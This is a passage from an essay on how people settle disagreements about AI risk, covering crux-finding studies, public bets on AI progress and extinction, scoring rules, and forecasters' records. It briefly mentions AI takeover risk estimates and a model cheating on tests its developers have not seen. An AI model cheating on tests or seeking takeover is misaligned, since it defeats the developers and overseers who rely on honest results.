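| Risk if there is one | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if there isn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two people's estimates of the chance that METR would find something into a single probability of about 22 percent. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic measure, the reduction was 5.35 percent. Most of the reduction would come from Yael worrying less if METR found nothing. Neither person expected the two of them to converge on a view midway between theirs.

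Even this small reduction depends on whose probabilities one uses. By Yael's probabilities, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael's two possible estimates average out to the current one and Blake hardly moves. The gap shrinks only because the calculation gives some weight to Blake's lower chance of a finding. People who expect to move towards an opponent's view should already have moved. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly argue that a question that could remove most of a large disagreement would probably have reduced it already.

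### When the crux is somebody else's opinion

Apart from the METR question, the events that mattered to one group mostly had little effect on the other's estimates. The table shows the groups' median answers, with the concerned group's first in each cell. Each figure is a separate median, so the estimates in a row don't have to average out.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
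|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
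| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |

Of the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The peers were superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned participants. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it wouldn't affect their estimate at all. The study's researchers calculated that the answer to this question would probably widen the disagreement. Both sides thought the alignment researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, and in that case the concerned participants would become more worried while the sceptics' estimates would stay the same.

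Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024) suggest two explanations in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, their forum summary of the study. One is normative influence, in which people go along with their social or intellectual peers. The other, which they think is more likely, is informational influence: if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something important. Support for this comes from one sceptic, who doubted that a change of mind among alignment researchers should matter but said that "it would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind".

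Still, participants were guessing how they would react years later, and few people would predict that they will give in to social pressure. It would help to ask how far their views would shift if their peers changed their minds but had no evidence the participants hadn't already seen. Any shift would then suggest a cause other than new information. Even if new information is the cause, the result is awkward for a community worried about groupthink. If the concerned participants are waiting for a handful of researchers to change their minds, that can start an information cascade, and an outside critic may have to persuade those researchers before anyone else will move.

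### Whether the search failed

If looking for cruxes is meant to bring people closer together, the project largely failed, even though it had willing participants, paid time and trained moderators, which few forum arguments have. By the three checks used for other practices, it had voice and plenty of engagement but very little uptake, although nobody yet knows which side should have changed its mind.

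The failure is less surprising because the researchers chose participants for their strong disagreement, and the sceptics had already kept their views through months of debate in the earlier tournament. The participants also had mostly arguments to exchange, whereas scientists in an adversarial collaboration can usually run an experiment.

Rosenberg and colleagues think the search found something more useful than agreement, which is that the two groups differed much more about the speed of change than about its long-run results. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. The concerned group saw a 40 percent chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the sceptics saw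 a 30 percent chance. The median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

Sceptics tended to multiply the probabilities of the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go right for it to survive. Either method can produce a small number, so a person's estimate depends heavily on which outcome they treat as the default. Theory alone seldom changed the minds of the sceptics, who wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

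This diagnosis could save people from arguing about the wrong things. Both groups' median answers implied that six of the questions didn't matter at all, including whether American economic growth would reach 4 percent a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems. Participants also disagreed about what explosive growth would mean for risk. Ten thought that a year of more than 15 percent growth in the world economy by 2070 would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought lower, and four thought it would make no difference.

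But "worldview" can also be a label for whatever disagreement remains when a search finds no cruxes. The researchers based this part of their account on participants' comments and didn't test it. It would be more convincing if the same people split in the same way over another subject. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the summary by Jhrosenberg and colleagues, found the focus on extinction confusing because he considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. A broader definition helps a little. When asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of people within five years, the concerned group gave a median of 32 percent and the sceptics gave 1 percent, which is still a very large difference.

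The study also suggests a deeper problem for double crux, because people may not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response. They also considered how high the risk would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, and their median estimate was 37 percent after about ten minutes' thought but 17 percent after an hour on a version of the same question. If people's cruxes change that much with a little more thought, one conversation may well settle on the wrong crux.

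Better questions might still help. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about AI risk, and linked such questions into simplified networks. These networks could show how several events together would change someone's view, which the 2023 study couldn't do because its questions covered each event separately.

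### Two rival forecasts and a missing crux

A later search for cruxes had a similar result. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month, and readers soon treated the two as opposites. That July, at a workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, Kapoor and an *AI 2027* co-author spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

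The two teams and Carlini instead wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan et al., 2025), which lists 11 points of agreement. Some are forecasts, for example that AI will be at least as important as the internet and that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, probably won't arrive before 2029. Others are policies that both teams support, including independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and government monitoring for a secret intelligence explosion. The search for a crux led to this agreement even though neither side abandoned its view of the long run, which suggests that people can sometimes agree on what to do without first finding the crux.

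The two sides don't agree on what the crux is, either. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, calls its biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". It expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become so capable that arguments about what AI can't do no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that self-improvement is not a crux for them, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the technology, in how slowly people and institutions adopt it. This is the lopsided kind of crux that Lewis described. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that people tended to talk past each other in written rebuttals, and that moderated conversations worked much better. They had held eight to ten of these conversations in a year.

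### What events can settle

Most of the 2023 study's questions run until 2030, and some of the most striking events they cover would do very little to settle the disagreement. The concerned group gave AI a 10 percent chance of passing the study's test for solving new mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20 percent. The median answers implied that if AI did pass, the concerned group would become slightly less worried and the sceptics would hardly change their view.

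People can also mistake an event for a crux. After OpenAI released GPT-5, interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that some disappointed users were adopting their view. They thought this made little sense because they expect AI to change society slowly even if its abilities keep improving fast, so neither a weak product nor a breakthrough should change people's minds about their view.

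The forecasts in the joint statement can't show which team is right either, because the teams agreed on them. Both teams expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029.

Two predictions by Narayanan and Kapoor are more useful because their opponents disputed them. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first is fairly easy to check, because people and AI systems can answer the same forecasting questions. The second is harder, because if AI proved much better than professional fundraisers at getting people to give to charity, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving isn't against a person's interests. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor read the reply by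 Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, several times and still couldn't tell exactly where he disagreed with them on these two predictions.

By the time the joint statement appeared, three members of the *AI 2027* team had already pushed back their forecasts for strong AGI. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors had given median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025 these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. That brought the three a little closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, but they attributed the change to events and improvements to their forecasting model, much as some concerned participants in 2023 had attributed theirs to the political response.

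Self-improvement is the most important test for the *AI 2027* team. It may matter to the other side too, since Narayanan and Kapoor concede they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. They planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system that would show when agents had become capable enough to transform parts of the real world. They think people disagree about the present as well as the future, and that better forecasts are of little use until someone can measure what is happening now.

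## Betting and scored forecasts

People who can't find the crux of a disagreement may still be able to bet on it. They need to name an event and agree on how to tell whether it has happened, but they don't have to understand each other's reasons.

### How a bet protects a dissenter

Suppose one member of a group thinks an event has a 30 percent chance, and everyone else thinks it has a 10 percent chance. They could bet at a price of 20 percent, halfway between the two. The dissenter wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't. By the dissenter's estimate, the expected profit is 0.3 × $80 − 0.7 × $20 = $10. By the group's estimate, the expected profit for whoever takes the other side is 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $80 = $10. Both sides expect to profit, so neither has to persuade the other before betting. The outcome determines who gets paid, regardless of either bettor's standing in the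 group.

In *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995), the economist Robin Hanson proposed markets where anyone could bet on disputed scientific questions. He thought researchers had too much incentive to hold fashionable views. The market price would show the consensus, and outsiders who thought it was wrong could make money by betting against it, without having to persuade a journal's referees. The economist Alex Tabarrok was more concerned with people who make confident claims and lose nothing when they are wrong. In a 2012 blog post, he called a bet "a tax on bullshit". He was defending the forecaster Nate Silver, who had offered a television host a bet on that year's presidential election.

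A single bet proves little, however. A dissenter who correctly gives an event a 30 percent chance and bets on it will still lose 70 percent of the time, and onlookers may remember only the loss.

### What conformity costs under a scoring rule

Forecasters can build a record without finding an opponent for every question. The usual way to grade them is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe.

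For the dissenter who believes 30 percent, the choice looks like this:

| Forecast | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, the dissenter's belief | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 10%, the group's view | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Going along with the group adds 0.04 to the forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better. In general, the expected penalty is the square of the gap between belief and report, so small misreports are penalised far less than large ones. Someone who believes 3 percent but says 1 percent adds only 0.0004, a hundredth as much. Many sceptics' estimates of the risk from AI are that low or lower, so the Brier score gives them very little reason to be exact. Under a logarithmic score, which is also proper, the penalty for the smaller misreport would be about a twelfth of the penalty for the larger one.

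Luck also affects the scores. On any one question, the dissenter has a 70 percent chance of getting a worse score than the group. If the same disagreement came up on 50 unrelated questions and the dissenter's probabilities were right, the dissenter would have the better total score about 92 percent of the time. In AI safety, there are seldom 50 unrelated questions on which the same people disagree.

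A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting their final beliefs, which may differ from their independent impressions. Suppose a dissenter's own evidence points to 30 percent, but the dissenter now believes 14 percent after giving weight to the others' views. Submitting 14 percent then gives the best expected score, so a group that also wants the 30 percent estimate has to ask for it separately.

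### Rankings and visible medians

Contests often undermine a proper scoring rule by giving a prize for finishing first. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 30 percent chance, and the best score on this one question wins the prize, with ties sharing it. If everyone is honest, each gets a tenth of the prize. But if one person says 29 percent, they will win the whole prize if the event doesn't happen, which is 70 percent likely. Once the others realise this, they will give even lower forecasts, and some will do better with an extreme forecast that the event will happen. Using more questions weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. People near the bottom of the rankings still have a reason to gamble, while a leader can protect a lead by copying the nearest rival. A ranked contest can therefore produce a lot of disagreement that doesn't reflect what the forecasters believe.

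A visible community median causes the opposite problem, because copying it is easy and usually scores well. *The copier line* analyses 423,396 forecasts on market questions in ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than they would have by copying the market price, and none scored significantly better after correction for multiple tests.

Copying the median forecast would be sensible for each forecaster but bad for the group, as in an information cascade. Forecasting sites can reduce the problem by hiding the median until people submit a first answer. They can also give credit only for improving on the median, so that copying well-known numbers would no longer make someone look like an expert.

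### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets on human extinction and wins can't collect. In 2012, the economist Garett Jones suggested a way around this, which the LessWrong post *Betting on bad futures* explains. The optimist pays the pessimist immediately, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world still exists on an agreed date.

The best-known bet on whether AI will end the world is between Caplan and Yudkowsky (Caplan, 2017). Caplan, who considers the fear of AI fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

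To see what this reveals, compare the bet with investing $100 for 13 years. If the investment earns 5 percent a year above inflation, it will grow to about $189. A chance of getting $200 is worth the same if the chance is about 94 percent. At that interest rate, the bet is fair to someone who puts the risk at about 6 percent. Caplan should accept it if he thinks the risk is lower, and Yudkowsky should accept if he thinks it is higher. The threshold depends heavily on the interest rate:

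| Interest above inflation | Value of $100 after 13 years | Risk at which the bet is fair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 5% | $189 | 6% |
| 5.5% | $201 | None |

At a real interest rate of 5.5 percent, Caplan could double his money without betting, so in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* he calls it primarily a bet that real rates will stay below that level. We therefore learn little from the bet about two people whose views everyone already knew were far apart. We can't tell from it whether a pessimist puts the risk at 10 percent or 90 percent.

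The bet might not even show that much, because someone who would otherwise borrow on a credit card could take Yudkowsky's side just to get a cheap loan. Yudkowsky had another motive, at least in jest. He asked Caplan to say in the announcement that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to end and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

Raising the stakes would make the bet more serious but harder to arrange. A pessimist benefits only by spending the money before the world ends, yet must still be able to repay the optimist if it doesn't. Even a small chance of default matters a lot. If Caplan thought there was a 5 percent chance that Yudkowsky would fail to pay for some ordinary reason, then at 5 percent interest he should accept only if he put the risk from AI below 1 percent. Wealth matters too, because someone with few savings would need better odds to risk $10,000.

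Under the bet's wording, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, so he could win even after a disaster that killed seven billion people. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. But Yudkowsky wins if somebody builds an AI and turns it loose because they like the idea. The two agreed on a third party to judge unclear cases, based mainly on what was happening to the rest of the universe's resources.

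Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation in January 2030. This bet is more informative because it has less than four years to run. At 5 percent interest, it makes sense for Colburn only if he puts the risk at roughly 40 percent or more. As a loan, it would cost him at least 19 percent a year above inflation.

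Caplan says that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him, and that people who really expected doom would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. The challenge is fair, but lenders want collateral, and someone who expects a catastrophe may care more about preventing it than about enjoying the time left.

Caplan handled vague terms differently in a $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky, which runs until the end of 2044. Karnofsky thinks AI may transform the world economy for better or worse, and Caplan doubts it will do anything dramatic soon. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins if Caplan judges it plausible that a condition such as an enormous rise in world output came true. Letting an opponent judge the outcome saves a lot of drafting. It works because Caplan has a public betting record to protect, and it wouldn't help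 two strangers on a forum.

### The bet on the mathematical olympiad

In autumn 2021 Yudkowsky spent weeks arguing online with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to improve fairly smoothly and to change the economy visibly before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky thought progress could be much more abrupt. They kept a rough score. In one transcript, Yudkowsky called a piece of October news "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later he thought a new program for learning Atari games, if the reports were true, outright falsified Christiano's view as it applied to present-day AI.

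Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky suggested events he thought were more likely in the world Christiano described than in his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year or a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect those either. He was willing to bet that the world economy would grow very fast before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was about to end.

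Christiano and Yudkowsky finally settled on a bet about whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six hard problems. The AI had to be built before the contest, and any year from 2022 to 2025 would count. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance below 8 percent, while Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

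Yudkowsky and Christiano bet "epistemic credit" instead of money. If one of them gave an outcome twice the probability that the other did, he would earn one bit of credit if it happened. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16 percent and Christiano put it at 8, so a gold medal would give Yudkowsky one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84.

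Christiano also said beforehand how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. This practice is unusual, and it is useful because the loser of a bet could otherwise decide afterwards that it never mattered.

In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, missing only the hardest, and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) calls the result of the bet less than clear-cut because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem. But the main prediction was about gold. Traders on the prediction site Manifold had earlier argued, on the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, over whether a newer model could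 win by answering an old paper. Christiano settled the question by saying that the system had to exist before the contest. He later conceded, and the market closed in Yudkowsky's favour that December.

The bet was a poor test of what the two men had been arguing about, as Christiano had warned. He called it a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said it had little bearing on whether progress is generally smooth. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far beyond any system. With different problems, the same systems might have missed gold or shown something new. Both men also forecast poorly. Their Brier penalties would have been about 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent.

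Christiano's views have since moved far beyond the update he had promised. In November 2026 he opened a lecture in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he had four more years of AI progress to consider, and neither he nor Yudkowsky, who as the winner had promised no update, seems to have publicly attributed a change of view to the bet. After the result, one reader remarked that they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

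### How forecasters have done on AI

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested scoring more broadly, with 169 specialists and superforecasters. Months of argument did not resolve their disagreements, as discussed in the section on cruxes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, AI specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent.

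The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

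| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four questions aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed all of them. The specialists' real advantage is therefore much smaller than the ratio of about 65 to 1, or six bits of credit, that comes from multiplying the four ratios together.

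Over all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much from climate technology, and the specialists were further off. For example, specialists predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that trends would continue. The median forecast did much better than the typical individual, but didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

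The institute most wanted to learn whether accurate forecasters had different views on extinction than less accurate ones, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. A good record on near-term questions therefore gave no reason to prefer either the optimists or the pessimists on extinction.

More recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low as well. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

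Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had scored 94 percent. He also gave only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026, and Todd now calls his estimate "woefully off". In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected something like this in about 2054.

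Todd's review is informal, and he chose which forecasts to include. His "almost everyone" is also a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which the median one-year forecasts were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the best result was 40.7. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Most of Todd's examples cover more than one year, and consistently underestimating growth leads to larger errors over longer periods.

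The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly puts questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose by 0.20 levels. The superforecasters had been more sceptical, but their average rose by 0.39 levels, which nearly closed the gap.

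The same survey asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. In May, while the survey was still running, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Yet the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The superforecasters' median was 2047. One fast year doesn't refute these dates, but people whose forecasts have repeatedly been too slow ought to wonder whether their long-range forecasts are also too slow.

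Forecasters also tend to change direction together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks well-known people's published AGI dates. During 2025, everyone who changed their date moved it later, except Todd. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. They may all have been responding to the same news, or partly to one another, and the dates alone don't show which. Forecasts submitted before anyone saw the others would help distinguish these explanations.

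### The dispute over the institute's survey

Forecast scores are useful only if people know what the question was. In November 2025, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to LEAP's first survey, which had asked participants to consider scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an expert eight hours, make songs as good as a record label's and, in some homes, load a dishwasher. The critic thought this was close to AGI and complained that the survey gave people who expected less progress no scenario to choose.

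A co-author of the report replied that participants only had to pick the closest scenario, so someone who expected less progress could choose the slow one, and added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Progress since then has weakened the critic's complaint, at least for software. But a sceptic who expected AI to stall still had to give the same answer as someone who expected exactly the slow scenario, so readers of the results couldn't tell them apart.

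The critic's second objection was stronger. The survey asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, looking back from the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. A panelist would answer 30 percent for the slow scenario whether they were certain of that share or thought it barely more likely than not. The institute had nevertheless reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. It later corrected this to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* carries the same correction, with thanks to titotal, a blogger who had analysed the error in detail and discussed it with the institute.

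This is a good example of all three checks, since a critic spoke up, an author answered on the merits, and the report changed. But the critic hadn't settled the second point alone and credited titotal with convincing the institute, so a correct objection apparently still benefited from a second person making it.

Researchers often use other people's judgements in place of an outcome that is hard to define or far away, which creates a problem for dissent that better wording doesn't fix. For example, LEAP's AGI question depends on whether most panelists agree that AGI exists, so a panelist who expects the others to be wrong should forecast their mistaken answer. If forecasts are scored against such answers, the scores reward knowledge of the consensus, and a lone dissenter who is right about AI can lose points.

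Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey by the institute, people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5 percent. When the question asked for odds of one in some number and included examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Scoring rules can't correct for this effect, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction occurred.

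### Whether accurate dissenters gained standing

Bets and scores are supposed to help people whom others would ignore, and there are a few signs that they do. Yudkowsky took Caplan seriously as an opponent because of Caplan's record. Todd calls *AI 2027* an especially aggressive scenario but counts it among the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. It even underestimated revenue, putting the leading AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

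In the olympiad bet, the link between winning and standing was much weaker. Christiano first wrote that if he and Yudkowsky had started with equal weight as experts, a gold medal should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. A commenter objected that neither man had studied the question carefully, and suggested an advantage of about 5 percent instead. Christiano moved his rule to a footnote and agreed that it might be reasonable not to change the weights much. He was probably right, but if one bet is too little evidence to change anyone's standing, people need to make many more bets, and Christiano and Yudkowsky had struggled to find even one.

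Scores can also count against dissenters, as they should when the dissenters are wrong. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought their colleagues expected powerful AI too soon, and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones would happen before 2026. The list included scoring above 80 percent on every subject in MMLU and spending the equivalent of $1 billion on computing to train one model. The offer turned a vague complaint about hype into claims that could be proved wrong, as a bet should. Traders in another Manifold market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, later gave them an 8 percent chance of winning.

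Critics who expect AI to disappoint are still making such offers. *Invitation for bets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes public bets against rapid growth at Anthropic and bets that the AI industry is in a bubble. Anthropic's revenue grew 112-fold between 2023 and 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach $514 billion in 2027, and the post offers to bet $20 that it won't reach even half of that. The stakes are small and would go to charity, because betting larger sums raises legal and practical problems. If nobody accepts, it will probably be because few believers hold such an extreme forecast or because $20 isn't worth the trouble, though it might also mean that they don't trust their own forecasts. A bet closer to what most believers expect would be a better test of that trust.

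There is little evidence that bets change anyone's standing. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict how fast AI would advance in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but he was already rich and famous. It is harder to find an obscure forecaster whose score led a funder to change a grant or an AI company to change a plan. For that to happen, someone with power would have to keep the scores and consult them before deciding.

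### Which beliefs scoring can reach

Of the AI safety community's beliefs, the expectation of fast AI progress is the easiest to score, because test results and company accounts arrive within months. So far, these have favoured people who expected fast progress, which weakens the charge that this common belief within AI safety is groupthink. The same people were dissenters among superforecasters and academic researchers, who mostly expected less progress.

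A forecast of when AGI will arrive is harder to score, because people disagree about what counts as AGI. The tournament avoided this problem in one question by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. This can be scored, though the answer depends on Bostrom's standards. Superforecasters gave a yes a 1 percent chance, and specialists gave it 9 percent.

Scoring can hardly test the belief that AI could kill everyone. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 10 percent and another at 0.1 percent. Nobody gains anything if humanity goes extinct, and if it survives, the second person gains only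 0.15 bits of epistemic credit, about what Christiano would have gained if no AI had won gold.

Repeated short-term forecasts would do somewhat better. In November 2026 Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10 percent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). If a pessimist gave 10 percent every year and a sceptic gave almost zero, the sceptic would need about seven years without a takeover to gain one bit, the amount Yudkowsky won on the olympiad. That is too slow to guide decisions about AI now, and the pessimist could reasonably say that precautions had lowered the risk in the meantime.

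The belief that safety research reduces the risk has the same difficulty, since humanity could survive either because the research worked or because the danger was never great. But people can bet on narrower claims, such as that a new training method will make a model cheat less often on a test its developers haven't seen. If the method fails, critics who bet against it can show its funders that they were right.

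## The 2022 effective altruism criticism contest

In 2022, some effective altruists held a public contest that paid for criticism. A contest can reward objections that critics can't turn into bets. For instance, no event will show that a moral theory is mistaken or that a charity has the wrong priorities.

Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), in *Announcing a contest*, invited anyone to submit critical work on effective altruism by 1 September. Lizka Vaintrob worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's forum, and the other two worked for related organisations. They thought good criticism was scarce because checking other people's work is slow and earns little credit. They also feared that members would defer to one another more as the movement grew. They quoted the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, who warned of a club where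 people "have to believe certain things" to get funding. The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried funded.

### How the contest worked

The organisers set aside $100,000 for first prizes of $20,000, second prizes of $5,000 and honourable mentions of $1,000. They said they might also give $100,000 to a piece likely to change the movement's course very significantly. People could enter anonymously or in private, ask for funding in advance, or earn 5 percent of a prize by referring somebody else's work.

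The main question for the judges was "to what extent did this cause me to change my mind about something important?" They would also look for seven virtues:

- critical: the piece questions some part of effective altruism, though it may conclude that the original was right;
- important: the issue affects how much good the movement can do;
- constructive and action-relevant: where possible, the piece recommends a specific and realistic change;
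- transparent and legible: readers can see how the author reached the conclusions, and can easily argue with them;
- aware: the author has looked for existing replies;
- novel: the argument is new, or the author presents an old one in a new way;
- focused: the piece deals with a few arguments about particular texts, decisions or claims.

An entry could win without having all seven.

The panel began with 13 people, including Open Philanthropy's chief of staff and four people with ties to CEA. No judge had a veto, at least two would read every entry, and judges with a conflict of interest would step aside. A reader asked for judges from outside the movement. Moorhouse replied that the panel showed the main organisations were taking part, and that insiders were best placed to notice which critiques deserved more attention. The point about insiders makes more sense for a critique of a spreadsheet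 than for a critique of assumptions that all the insiders share.

The organisers received 341 entries, more than they had expected. They disqualified about 45, mostly for being written too early, and chose about 60 finalists. The judges cast nearly 800 votes. Two votes per entry would account for 682 of those, leaving fewer than 120 for further opinions, so two readers decided the outcome for most entries. Two readers are probably enough to spot an arithmetic error, but an unfamiliar argument might need more patient readers.

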